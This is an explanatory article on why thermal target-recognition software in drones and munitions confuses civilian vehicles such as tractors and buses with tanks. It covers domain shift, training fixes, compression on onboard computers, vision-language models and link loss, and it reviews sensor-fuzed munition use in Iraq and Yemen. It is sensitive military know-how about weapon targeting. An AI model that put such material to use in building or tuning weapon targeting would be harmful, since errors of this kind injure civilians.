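YOLOv5s scored almost four times as high at 5 kilometres as at 4.5, even though the vehicles look slightly smaller at 5. The likely reason is that it had trained on other frames from the 5-kilometre clips. It also did worse at 2.5 kilometres than at 3.5. Poster and colleagues attribute this to the background, since the clips from 3 to 4.5 kilometres share one view of the valley and those at 2.5 show a different one. The background can't be the only cause, because the result at 4.5 kilometres was the worst despite the familiar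 view. At that distance the average vehicle covers only about 13 by 5 pixels, which leaves little of the vehicle to learn from.

Their own network did better on unfamiliar clips because they limited the size of the region of the picture that could influence each prediction. In a typical network, each layer combines neighbouring values, so a layer with a 3 by 3 filter widens this region by two pixels. Each time the network halves the resolution of its internal map, every later layer widens the region by twice as much. Standard detectors halve the resolution early and often, so the region grows very large.

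Poster and colleagues tried ten region sizes. At 3.5 kilometres, a region of 41 by 41 pixels scored best, at 0.867. At 2.5 kilometres, where the vehicles appear larger, 105 by 105 pixels scored best, at 0.674. A region wider than the image scored 0.396 at that range. Their final network combines the 41-pixel and 105-pixel regions.

A larger standard network did not help. YOLOv5x, the biggest version, scored 0.261 at 2.5 kilometres and 0.068 at 4.5, well below the small version, YOLOv5s. On a much more varied set of visible-light aerial images, YOLOv5x scored higher, at 0.640 against 0.549. The larger network seems to have used its extra capacity to memorise the valley when the training images offered little else to learn.

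Earlier DSIAC experiments mostly tested whether software could find a vehicle, not whether it could identify it. *YOLOatr* reports the results of Cuellar and Mahalanobis (2021), who trained detectors on vehicles at 4.0 and 4.5 kilometres. YOLOv3 scored 95.9% at those distances and 3.5% at 5.0 kilometres. Mask R-CNN, another standard detector, fell from 93.7% to 1.3%. Poster and colleagues found that the average vehicle is less than half a pixel narrower at 5.0 kilometres than at 4.5, so size can hardly explain the drop.

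MTINet, a network for finding small moving vehicles in infrared video, scored 95% on the same test at 5.0 kilometres. Giving YOLOv3 several frames at once raised its score to only 20.7%. Movement is a useful cue in this dataset because every vehicle is driving. It would not help to find a parked tank, and movement alone would not distinguish a tank from a tractor, since both can move.

McIntosh and colleagues (2020) derived TCRNet's filters mathematically to make targets stand out from clutter. According to *YOLOatr*, TCRNet scored 83% at 2.5 to 3.5 kilometres after training at 1.0 to 2.0 kilometres, and the YOLOatr model scored 85.5%. *YOLOatr* lists this as a ten-class recognition test in its comparison table, but states in its text that McIntosh's work covers only detection.

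If the text is right, *YOLOatr* detected most vehicles at new distances but scored only 0.377 when it also had to name them. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different training distances, but it suggests that a detector can still draw boxes around vehicles in an unfamiliar scene when its labels are no longer reliable. An operator who sees the boxes in the right places may assume the labels are right too.

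### Temperature and season

The strongest recent measurement of how temperature affects a detector comes from images of drones. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested YOLO detectors on long-wave thermal footage from the CST dataset. The detector missed 65.3% of drones in frames marked for thermal crossover, when the drone and its surroundings are close to the same temperature, compared with 37.7% in the other frames. Crossover affected more than half of the drones in the dataset.

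Lenhard and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the effect of crossover from that of other conditions, such as the background. Their footage covers different seasons, but they did not report results by season. The size of the effect may also be quite different for vehicles, because a tank is much larger than a drone and has a large diesel engine that stays visible when the rest of the vehicle fades.

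For military vehicles, the available comparison is between day and night. *YOLOatr* reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) scored 99.5% on four DSIAC vehicles at 5 kilometres by night and 85.5% by day. *YOLOatr*'s own scores were 99.5% and 88.3%. According to Poster and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attributed the gap to stronger contrast at night. These detectors had trained on frames from the same clips they were tested on, so the scores show how much harder the day images are, but not how well a detector trained only on night images would do by day.

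A change of season could cause larger errors than a change of hour, because the ground, vegetation and vehicles all change together. A developer would need images of tractors as well as tanks from both seasons to measure the effect on false calls.

### Place and height

A new place can change the background, the viewing angle and the apparent size of the vehicles at once. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on three sets of long-wave thermal drone images (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). It scored 0.633 on new images from those sets and 0.508 on Kust4K, a fourth set with a similar view from above. It scored 0.256 on VTUAV, which drones filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, whereas most of the training images were taken from 80 metres or higher.

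These scores can't be compared with *YOLOatr*'s, because Eker and colleagues averaged over stricter overlap requirements, up to 95%. Their detector also had only one class, "vehicle", so the results don't show how often it would confuse one type of vehicle with another.

Detection scores can fall even when the camera stays the same. *The MONET dataset* (2023) contains thermal drone images from two rural scenarios, recorded with the same sensor. Detectors trained on one scenario did significantly worse on the other.

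Training on more images from one place doesn't necessarily make a detector work better elsewhere. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents the LYNRED set of thermal road scenes, compares detectors trained on several such sets. Those trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other sets, though LLVIP is far larger than most of them. In tests with drones, Lenhard and colleagues found that a detector trained on 18,460 frames from one dataset scored 0.746 on a second dataset, while a detector trained on 49,741 frames from that second dataset scored 0.685. Those scores counted quite loosely placed boxes as correct, and the order of the two detectors changed under stricter requirements.

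### Another camera

Cameras differ in waveband, optics, resolution and how they turn measurements into a picture. A thermal sensor typically records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and the camera compresses this to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image. Many cameras adjust the compression from frame to frame. If a burning vehicle enters the scene, the camera may use most of its grey levels for the fire and leave few to distinguish a tank's hull from its turret. It is usually impossible to recover the original measurements from the saved image.

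One of Lenhard and colleagues' datasets comes close to a controlled test of changing the camera. Two long-wave cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, filmed the same drone flights from slightly different viewpoints. On InfraTec images, a detector trained on FLIR images scored 0.459, while one trained on InfraTec images scored 0.690. On FLIR images, the InfraTec-trained detector scored 0.614, almost as high as the FLIR-trained detector's 0.625. A developer who tests a change of camera in only one direction could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

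In some FLIR footage, the overall contrast suddenly shifted, probably because of the camera's automatic adjustment, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. A similar shift could cause a detector to lose a tank it is following or change the tank's label.

False alarms also rose when everything changed at once. A detector trained and tested on CST was wrong in 3% of its detections, while detectors trained on other datasets and tested on CST were wrong in up to 76%. Even the detector trained on CST repeatedly labelled aircraft as drones, and it sometimes did the same with characters from the camera's on-screen display. The aircraft errors are direct evidence that a thermal detector can mistake a look-alike for its target.

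The choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of network. On CST, scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.747 depending on the training set, but only from 0.648 to 0.759 across seven versions of YOLO trained on CST. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to know where and with what camera a system's training images were made than which network it uses.

### From visible light to heat

Developers often start with visible-light images because they have more of them. In *Meta-UDA*, VS, Poster and colleagues (2021) tested a detector trained on visible-light DSIAC images on mid-wave thermal ones. It scored 0.052 with eight vehicles at 1 to 5 kilometres. At 1 kilometre alone it scored 0.322, and at 5 kilometres zero.

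For comparison, VS and colleagues report a score of 0.714 for a detector that did not have to cross from one kind of image to the other. They describe it in the text as trained and tested on visible-light images, but in the table's caption as tested on thermal ones. Either way, its test images came from the same clips as its training images, so 0.714 is probably too high for a fair comparison. The drop is still very large for vehicles that the detector had already seen from every side.

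### Varying the training images

The easiest fix is augmentation, which means altering the training images to make them more varied. *YOLOatr* changed the brightness, size and position of vehicles, blended pairs of images and pasted vehicles into other scenes. Together with changes to the network, this raised the score at 3.0 kilometres from 0.263 to 0.377. The study doesn't show how much of that gain came from augmentation.

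Eker and colleagues also inverted images at random, so that their detector learned from pictures showing hot objects in white and others showing them in black. This prepares a detector for cameras with either setting. It imitates thermal crossover poorly, because inversion reverses the engine along with the hull, whereas a running engine stays hot throughout crossover.

Adding real images from other cameras can increase false alarms. In *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five methods for finding tiny infrared targets, trained on one dataset or on several. On the first dataset, four of the five gave more false alarms after training on several. The rate roughly doubled for two methods and rose more than a hundredfold for another, while the share of targets found barely changed. To address this, they match the average brightness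 of images from each source, paste targets onto similar backgrounds and add noise. They report better results than earlier methods, but matching the average brightness can't restore detail that a camera has already discarded.

### Adapting without labels

Domain adaptation tries to make a network work in new conditions for which developers have images but no labels. VS and colleagues used labelled visible-light images and unlabelled thermal ones. They added two small classifiers to the detector, which tried to tell from its internal features whether an image was visible-light or thermal. One looked at the whole image and the other at each possible object. Training then adjusted the detector so that these classifiers would fail. The total error to reduce was:

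L = L_detection (visible images) + L_adaptation (visible and thermal images)

The first term rewards correct labels and boxes. For the second, training reverses the signal from the two added classifiers before it reaches the detector, which pushes the detector towards features that look alike in both kinds of image. If a wheel produces the same features in visible light and in heat, what the network learned about wheels from labelled photographs should also work on thermal images. VS and colleagues also tuned the detector's starting point to make this adjustment smoother.

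The method raised the score over all distances from 0.052 to 0.091, while an earlier adaptation method reached 0.062. At 1 kilometre, the score rose from 0.322 to 0.419. Even with these gains, the detector is far from usable at long range.

The gains from adaptation were also uneven. At 1 kilometre, the detector's score rose from 0.239 to 0.674 for the BRDM-2 armoured car and from 0.463 to 0.515 for the T-72, but fell from 0.269 to 0.166 for the pickup, one of the two civilian vehicles in the set. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed this decline.

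### Local images, real and generated

Eker and colleagues compared several ways of preparing their detector for a new place. They took labelled visible-light drone images from the two new datasets and used AI image generators to turn them into thermal-looking ones. The generators were trained on the three original datasets, without any thermal images from the new ones. The table gives the scores on real thermal images.

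| Local images added to training | Kust4K (similar view) | VTUAV (low flight) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.256 |
| Colour photographs | 0.571 | 0.301 |
| The same photographs in grey | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| Generated thermal images | 0.600 | 0.373 |
| Best mix of grey and generated images | 0.624 | 0.416 |
| Real thermal images | 0.675 | 0.523 |

Turning the photographs grey achieved about half of the gain from real thermal images on Kust4K and 30% on VTUAV. Much of that gain therefore came from examples of the local scenes, angles and vehicle sizes, which ordinary photographs also show. The best mix achieved 69% of the gain on Kust4K and 60% on VTUAV. One of the generators lowered the scores to 0.463 and 0.211 because it sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer matched their positions.

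Real local thermal images worked best by a clear margin. VTUAV supplied only 1,028 training images, yet the score on that dataset doubled. The score on the original three datasets also rose slightly, from 0.633 to 0.638, so the detector kept what it had learned. These results are close to a best case, because the added images and the test images came from the same datasets. Local images from one week would help less in the next season.

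### Vehicles that were never in the data

None of these fixes teaches a classifier about a type of vehicle that is missing from all of its data. If augmentation makes the network accept a wider range of images as tanks, it may even start classifying some tractors as tanks.

Domain adaptation can fail in a similar way. Suppose half of the labelled images show tanks and half show pickups, while the unlabelled local images are divided equally between tanks, pickups and tractors. Training is meant to make the two collections indistinguishable to the network. Since the labelled collection contains only tanks and pickups, this can succeed only if the tractors' features come to overlap with those of tanks or pickups. The closer the match, the more confidently the classifier may label a tractor as a tank or a pickup. VS and colleagues had the same eight vehicles in both collections, so their experiment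 could not reveal this problem.

Generated images come closer to a solution. If someone labels the tractors in local photographs, a generator can produce thermal-looking images of them, and the developer can add a tractor class. But a photograph doesn't show which parts of a vehicle are warm, and Eker and colleagues point out that their generators can only reproduce heat patterns found in their training data. A generator trained on cars may give a tractor a car's heat pattern, and the classifier could then fail to recognise a real tractor with a hot engine and exhaust.

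Retraining on real local images works for new vehicles if the images include them and the labels name them correctly. Eker and colleagues merged all their vehicles into one class, so the detector learned from their local images to locate vehicles but not to tell types apart. A team that filmed and labelled the tractors around its base in June could expect fewer false calls on tractors that month, but it would have to film again in August to cover the combine harvesters that come out then.

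## What running on a small onboard computer changes

A retrained classifier still has to fit on the computer that the drone, munition or vehicle carries. A classifier small enough to do this is called an edge classifier. A large computer on the ground could run a bigger one, but it would need the drone's video, and jamming can cut the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank report based on dozens of interviews, lists jamming among the main obstacles to target recognition and concludes that the software has to work onboard when the link is weak or intermittent. Even a good link adds delay, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second.

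### What a drone can carry

Many of the Ukrainian recognition modules that CSIS describes are smaller than a bar of soap. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* mentions one that costs about $70. Larger reconnaissance drones carry more powerful computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of measuring cucumbers with a colour and depth camera, a detector took 1,929 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 54 metres in that time. Faster hardware needs more power. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) processed a satellite image tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 17 milliseconds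 on a board that drew 30 watts.

Cheap cameras limit the training data as well as what the drone can see. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge store of drone footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. She expects software trained on this footage to tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian.

According to a CSIS report, onboard recognition works at about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. These figures come from interviews, not published tests. One system in the report uses an ordinary digital camera, and its classes include tanks and civilian cars, minivans and trucks. The report doesn't mention buses or tractors among them.

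### Making a network smaller

Developers can shrink a network by giving it fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), feeding it smaller images or storing its numbers less precisely.

Having fewer parameters seems to matter less than one might expect. In Poster and colleagues' thermal tests, the smallest YOLOv5 did better at new distances than the largest. On thermal footage of drones, Lenhard and colleagues found much the same failures in YOLO detectors of every size they tried, and thermal crossover raised the miss rate most in all of them. The Ukrainian defence ministry's footage analysts prefer small models, each specialised in one kind of footage, because they have found them more accurate than a single general one. But if a model is trained on only a few kinds of vehicle, more of the vehicles in its footage will be kinds it was not trained to recognise.

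Shrinking the image does more obvious harm. Halving the input's width and height cuts the computation to about a quarter, but it also halves the vehicle's width and height in pixels, as doubling the distance would. With the camera in the earlier example, a tank at 2 kilometres would shrink from 14 × 5 pixels to 7 × 2. Cutting the frame into four full-resolution tiles avoids this but takes four times as long as processing one reduced image. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a low-power detector for tracking people from the air found 80% of people who were 32 to 72 pixels tall and 59% of those who were 12 to 20 pixels tall.

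Storing numbers less precisely is called quantization. Networks normally learn with 32-bit numbers, and developers convert them to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones afterwards. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the software chooses a step size s and rounds each value x to the nearest multiple of it:

x ≈ s × round(x / s)

Converting a network to 8 bits rounds its values to multiples of a fixed step, and a badly chosen step can stop a detector from working. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, converting the whole network cut its size from 41.7 to 11.1 megabytes and its time per image to 793 milliseconds, but it no longer detected anything. Its output combined box positions, which ran from 0 to 640, with confidence scores from 0 to 1, and the software used a single step of 7.71 for both. A confidence of 0.85 is about a ninth of that step, so it rounded to zero. Leaving the output layers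 at full precision fixed this but raised the time per image to 1,406 milliseconds. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports a similar case with visible-light images, in which an 8-bit detector gave every class a score of zero. The researchers did not find the cause.

In *Moving Like a Human*, the original detector scored 0.702 in average precision. The 8-bit version scored 0.694 when the developers set the rounding steps from the smallest and largest values in sample data, but only 0.361 with the software library's default method. Because the lower-scoring version still found people, its loss of accuracy would be harder to notice than a complete failure, and a quick trial might have missed it.

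Conversion to 8 bits, when done well, can have little effect on accuracy in infrared too. *Dual-Integrated Low-Latency Single-Lens Infrared Computational Imaging for Object Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-bit detector on a small drone with an infrared camera ran faster and used less memory, while its detection accuracy stayed stable.

### What average accuracy can hide

Average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy drops for particular classes or in particular conditions. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this concern in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), and newer studies have measured the effect in more detail, mostly on visible-light images.

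Goudemant and colleagues converted a detector for 43 classes of vessel to 8 bits. At the same threshold, it missed 394 vessels instead of 267, while its false alarms fell from 236 to 198. Most vessels got lower scores, so more fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold recovered most of the missed vessels but brought more false alarms.

The detector's average precision at finding vessels of any type fell from 86.1% to 81.4%. When it also had to name the type, its mean average precision on the ten most common classes fell about twice as far, from 68.9% to 59.0%. Goudemant and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to a few rare classes, which count as much in this average as common ones, and partly to vessels that were boxed twice with different labels. Tractors would probably be rare in a military dataset, so accuracy at labeling them could fall in the same way.

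The 8-bit detector missed more vessels, but the share of detected vessels given the wrong type barely changed, rising from 14.1% to 14.4%. This comparison may make the 8-bit detector look slightly better than it is, because the vessels it still found were probably the easier ones.

Compression can do more harm when the images are poor. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) converted several networks to 4 bits and tested them on clean and degraded photographs. One network's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean photographs, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on those with severely reduced contrast. A heat image near thermal crossover also has little contrast, so a similar loss seems likely there, though they did not test this. Another network, ResNet50, lost almost no accuracy, but the conversion had hardly shrunk it, so its result is weak evidence that 4-bit conversion is safe.

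Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) reached a partly opposite conclusion in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, after more than 700,000 evaluation runs on models that match photographs with text. At 8 bits, the models that kept their normal accuracy improved by a relative 8.9% on average on images with artificial noise, blur or weather. The researchers suggest that rounding removes the fine detail that such noise disturbs most. They used a gentler 8-bit conversion and excluded models that it had damaged, which may explain much of the difference from *Recti-Q*.

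Losing fine detail also made the models rely more on the background. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones. A simple conversion widened the relative accuracy gap by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A more elaborate method left the gap almost unchanged at 8 bits and widened it by 4.0 points with 4-bit weights. If a thermal classifier has learned to associate tanks with scrub, heavy compression could therefore make it more likely to label a tractor in scrub as a tank.

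Compression can also change what a confidence score means. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. In a large set of tests by Bouguerra and colleagues, calibration improved in nearly 40% of the 8-bit runs but got considerably worse for models trained on noisy web data. Multiplying all of a model's scores by one suitable number corrected most of the calibration error and left the compressed models better calibrated than the originals.

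Rescaling the confidence scores may not work for small objects in thermal images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared drone footage, attributes poor calibration to the training and reports that rescaling the scores afterwards can't correct it. According to the paper, earlier researchers tried to make such detectors accurate but did not check whether the confidence scores were reliable. A developer who chose a threshold before compressing a network should at least choose it again afterwards.

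There is less evidence that compression makes a model worse at detecting unknown objects. In Bouguerra and colleagues' tests, a model's ability to flag unfamiliar photographs rose and fell almost exactly with its accuracy, and a few 8-bit models became slightly better at it. A developer would have to repeat the test on the compressed network, using heat images of vehicles left out of training, to find out whether this also holds for tractors.

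### Large general models on heat images

If the confusion comes only from narrow training, models trained on images of almost everything should avoid it. Vision-language models write answers to questions about a picture, and open-vocabulary detectors search a picture for whatever a user names. Both learn from huge collections of photographs from the web, which include plenty of tractors and school buses.

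*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 2,595 DSIAC images of eight vehicle classes, without training them on the dataset. YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, located each vehicle, and the model under test then named it. The table gives the accuracy of five models when they described the vehicle before choosing from a list of labels that included "novel".

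| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3 to 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| CogVLM | 68.1% | 58.0% | 20.7% |
| LLaVA-Next | 53.8% | 48.8% | 17.2% |
| CLIP | 18.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

The best models did about as well at 2 kilometres as at 1, but only half as well beyond 3. The paper doesn't specify whether the images were infrared or visible-light. If they were infrared, Poster and colleagues' measurements imply that the vehicles were about 29 pixels wide at 2 kilometres, 19 at 3 and 13 at 4.5. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

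The study also tested the models without a list of labels, but those scores can't show whether a model separates tanks from tractors. The researchers counted the most common answer for each class as correct, so a model that called most tractors "tank" would score high on tractors.

Individual examples are mixed. YOLO-World could not name a tank or a tractor. In simulated rain, GPT-4o recognised a tractor that the smaller LLaVA-Next called an all-terrain vehicle, but labelled a tank a boat. One model mistook an armoured personnel carrier in a thermal image for a tank until the researchers had it describe the vehicle before naming it. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that the large models' advantage over YOLO-World was smaller on thermal images than on colour or greyscale ones. They published no separate scores for tractors or buses.

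Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Det*, also found uneven performance on heat images when they compared open-vocabulary detectors that had not been trained on labelled ones. Average precision ranged from 0.025 to 0.096 on FLIR-V2, a set of thermal road scenes, and from 0.186 to 0.511 on CAMEL, another thermal set. Their own detector, trained on more than a million photographs converted into artificial heat images, scored highest on both. On FLIR-V2, it scored 0.882 for large cars, close to the 0.958 of a detector trained on real, labelled thermal images, but only 0.006 for motorcycles. Small and rare objects were difficult even for the detector trained on real thermal images, which Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute to sensor limits and object size.

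Vision-language models can do well on simple questions about thermal images. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 78% and 86% of questions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, scored highest, at 86.3%, ahead of a model that the researchers had adapted to thermal images (82.2%). *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 harder questions and found that they consistently failed to reason about temperature and often fell back on stock answers. Outlines may be enough to identify what is in a street scene, but telling a tank from a tractor can depend on which parts are hot.

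A drone's view from above also makes recognition harder, even in visible light. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that the best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 27.6%. YOLO-World scored 2.8%, mainly because it missed nearly all the objects.

### The model's share and the image's share

A general model removes one cause of the confusion because it can label a vehicle a "tractor". At 1 or 2 kilometres, the best general models correctly named nearly three-quarters of the DSIAC vehicles without having been trained on them. When a vehicle is that large in the picture, a narrow classifier's mistakes are due in large part to its class list and training.

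Poster and colleagues' narrow thermal network scored 0.844 in mean average precision at 3.5 kilometres, where a vehicle is about 17 pixels wide. Its training included no images from that distance, though the background was familiar. A heat image that small can still contain enough detail to tell apart most of a small set of known vehicles, so the general models' poor results beyond 3 kilometres probably reflect unfamiliar images as well as lost detail. At 4.5 kilometres, where a vehicle is about 13 pixels wide, the narrow network scored only 0.273.

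When a target is less than about 15 pixels wide, or during thermal crossover, the image is probably the main limit, and a larger model would help little. Otherwise, a broader list of classes and real thermal images of the right vehicles should help both small and large models. This boundary is rough because the two studies used different measures.

A general model is hard to run onboard partly because it needs so much memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, while the uncompressed detectors in the cucumber and waste studies take up 42 megabytes or less. The more powerful onboard computers may have room for such a model, but converting it to 4 bits can cause the losses described above. General models are also hard to use in real time, according to a 2025 study by Ranasinghe and colleagues, who suggested using them to train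 smaller ones.

*Thermal-Det* already does something similar. A large language model helps train the detector, and the developers remove it before use. This can give a small detector a wider vocabulary, but the detector may also learn the larger model's mistakes about thermal images.

### When the link fails

Losing the link matters least when a person has already chosen the target. In the "last-mile targeting" that the Kyiv Independent describes, a pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone continues towards it if jamming cuts the connection. But the pilot can then no longer call off the attack if a closer view shows a bus. CSIS reports that people in Ukraine still decide whether to attack and can override the software, but overriding it requires a working link.

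If the software chooses the target, losing the link means that no person can check its choice. Suppose it labels 30 of 1,000 tractors as tanks and a person watching the video rejects 20 of those labels. Ten false calls remain with the link and 30 without it. The person may notice that the supposed tank is pulling a plough or waiting at a bus stop, though they can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. The person would also check any vehicle that the software rejects as unknown, so designers have to decide in advance what the system does with such a vehicle when the link is lost.

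A drone that is out of contact also loses access to outside information, leaving it with only its own sensors and whatever its crew loaded before take-off. Ukraine's Delta network, for example, combines drone and satellite images with sound recordings, intercepted messages and reports from other units. Someone with access to it might know that buses are evacuating a village along a certain road.

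Correcting an error also takes longer. When a new type of aerial threat appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening stations, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it, then updates all the stations remotely. Corrections to an image classifier can be tiny. The smallest add-on in Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues' study takes up 6 kilobytes. But sending even that requires a link, and the developers have to know about the error first. If a one-way attack drone hits a tractor after losing contact, the impact may destroy the only images of the mistake, and every other drone with the same software can repeat it.

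## Failures reported from demonstrations and war

Outsiders almost never see the images that a weapon's software processed before a strike. They rely on wreckage, witnesses, officials' remarks and the occasional demonstration video, and the resulting reports often confuse two kinds of error. One is a recognition error, such as labeling a tractor as a tank, which better recognition software would prevent. The other is choosing the wrong target, such as an army truck carrying a family, which can happen even when the software labels everything correctly.

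### Sensor-fuzed munitions

The oldest cases involve sensor-fuzed munitions. An aircraft or gun delivers a container that releases several small charges. Each charge scans the ground with an infrared sensor, often combined with a laser or radar, and fires if an object's heat and shape match its programmed target profile. If it finds no match, it is supposed to destroy itself.

Textron Systems, the American maker of the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, says its charges can sense, classify and engage a target such as an armoured vehicle. Bofors, the Swedish maker of the 155 BONUS shell, says its charges ignore any object whose shape or heat falls outside the target profile. By that account, a bus is safe only if its shape or heat differs enough from that of the vehicles the profile covers. Neither company's claim includes a figure for how often its charges mistake other objects for targets.

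The main published criticism is brief. In *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021), Jenzen-Jones, an arms specialist, writes that older models have only a "limited ability" to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while newer models do better. He cites a 2009 publication by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining and gives no test results. He applies the criticism to older models still in service in one passage and to most existing models in another. He also argues that these weapons can reduce harm to civilians, but notes that some have a deliberately wide target profile that includes unarmoured vehicles. A civilian lorry could match such a profile without any malfunction.

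The failure rate usually quoted for the CBU-105, below 1%, measures how often charges are left unexploded on the ground, not how often they pick the wrong target. A charge that exploded as designed over a school bus would count as a success. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons of this general type but exempts some sensor-fuzed ones that meet certain conditions, including on the number and weight of the charges. Each charge must also be designed to detect and engage a single target object, but the treaty doesn't require evidence that it can tell a tank from a bus.

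### Iraq in 2003

US forces first used these weapons in combat in Iraq in 2003, with some success. The Army fired 108 SADARM artillery shells, whose charges combine infrared sensors with radar, and two of its artillery officers credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. Each shell carries two charges, so about 22% of the 216 charges destroyed a vehicle, if none destroyed more than one. The rest may have found nothing, missed, failed to explode or hit something else. The officers reported that commanders asked for SADARM rather than massed artillery to destroy stationary vehicles.

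The Air Force dropped 88 CBU-105s, which use infrared and laser sensors. Sergeant John Knight, who directed air strikes for American and Kurdish troops near Kirkuk, requested 16 of them against armoured vehicles, guns, support vehicles and soldiers along a ridge. He later said, in material Textron published, that they had destroyed more enemy vehicles than 16 ordinary bombs could have. Iraqi troops were defending the ridge, so there were probably few civilian vehicles on it. The attack was therefore good evidence that the charges could find vehicles, but it did little to test whether they could tell one kind from another.

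*Air Force Procurement Requests*, a 2004 publication by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that the CBU-105 could reduce harm to civilians, but adds that nobody had yet fully evaluated its performance in combat. The group later wrote that multiple failures in Iraq cast doubt on the claimed reliability of better than 99%. The reliability figure concerns whether the charges worked, and neither account identifies a civilian vehicle that a charge mistook for a military one.

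### Yemen in 2015

In 2015, a Saudi-led coalition fighting Houthi forces used CBU-105s in Yemen. A Saudi military spokesman told CNN that the coalition had used them against armoured vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2015) describes a visit to the site of one attack, near the village of al-Amar. A resident recalled about 40 parachutes coming down on market day, when hundreds of people were there. They fled, leaving their cars and livestock behind.

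The researchers found six small craters in the asphalt, consistent with the weapon's charges, and a canister with one charge still inside. The attack wounded two or three people, at least two of them probably civilians. The nearest military site that residents knew of was 2 to 3 kilometres away. Cars parked beside a market might match a loose target profile, but the researchers did not report finding a vehicle hit by a charge.

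The charges are designed to explode above the ground, but the resident heard no explosions in the air. He heard about 15 on the ground over the next two hours and 20 more the next day, so many of the charges had probably malfunctioned.

Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) covers at least five attacks with CBU-105s. In December 2015, villagers at al-Hayma, on the west coast, watched the wind carry some of the parachutes away from a port and towards their homes. The charges struck several houses and wounded a 15-year-old boy, a four-year-old girl and her mother, whose lower leg doctors had to amputate. Two witnesses thought a weapon had followed them, but Human Rights Watch explains that these weapons can't detect people.

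A charge is meant to explode even if it finds no target, so an explosion at a house doesn't prove that the sensor mistook the house for a vehicle. Jenzen-Jones asks whether a charge that destroys itself can still fire at whatever is below, but he doesn't settle the question. In al-Hayma, the wind explains why the charges reached the village, but not what set each of them off.

The report closest to a recognition error is hearsay. Several people told Human Rights Watch that they had heard of cluster munitions hitting a military truck with a family inside, on a mountain road between Amran and the city of Hajjah. A local news outlet reported a similar incident. If the story is true and the weapon was a CBU-105, the sensor may well have recognised the truck correctly, but no infrared sensor could have detected that the passengers were a family.

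The investigations in Yemen established that CBU-105s wounded civilians and that some charges failed to work. They did not establish that the weapons' sensors misclassified an object in any of the attacks.

### A tree in a car park

There is clearer evidence of misclassification by trained classifiers, though not from combat. Breaking Defense's *Industry Starts Work On Weapons That Can See; Autonomy Comes Next* describes a 2020 industry event at which David Viens, a vice-president of the camera maker FLIR, presented a drone called Skyraider. The drone has an onboard neural network, which Viens said would reduce the operator's workload through "autonomous target selection". He also spoke of software that could tell armed people from unarmed ones and military vehicles from civilian ones.

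In the video shown at the event, the software briefly drew the same box around a tree as around a person walking a few feet away, and a screenshot shows both labelled as people. FLIR is best known for thermal cameras, but it is unclear from the article whether the video was thermal.

The same screenshot shows two vehicles, both labelled only "vehicle", so it is not evidence for or against the claim about military and civilian vehicles. A brief error like the tree might not affect a system that waits for the same label in 30 frames in a row, but it would affect one that acts on a single frame.

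At the same event, Patrick Biltgen of the defence contractor Perspecta blamed training data for this kind of weakness. He said algorithms mostly learn what things look like in ideal conditions, and asked whether developers should deliberately favour "the weird stuff". According to the article, many algorithms are also designed to discard outliers, which would remove the examples a network most needs to handle unfamiliar scenes.

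### The Air Force's confident recogniser

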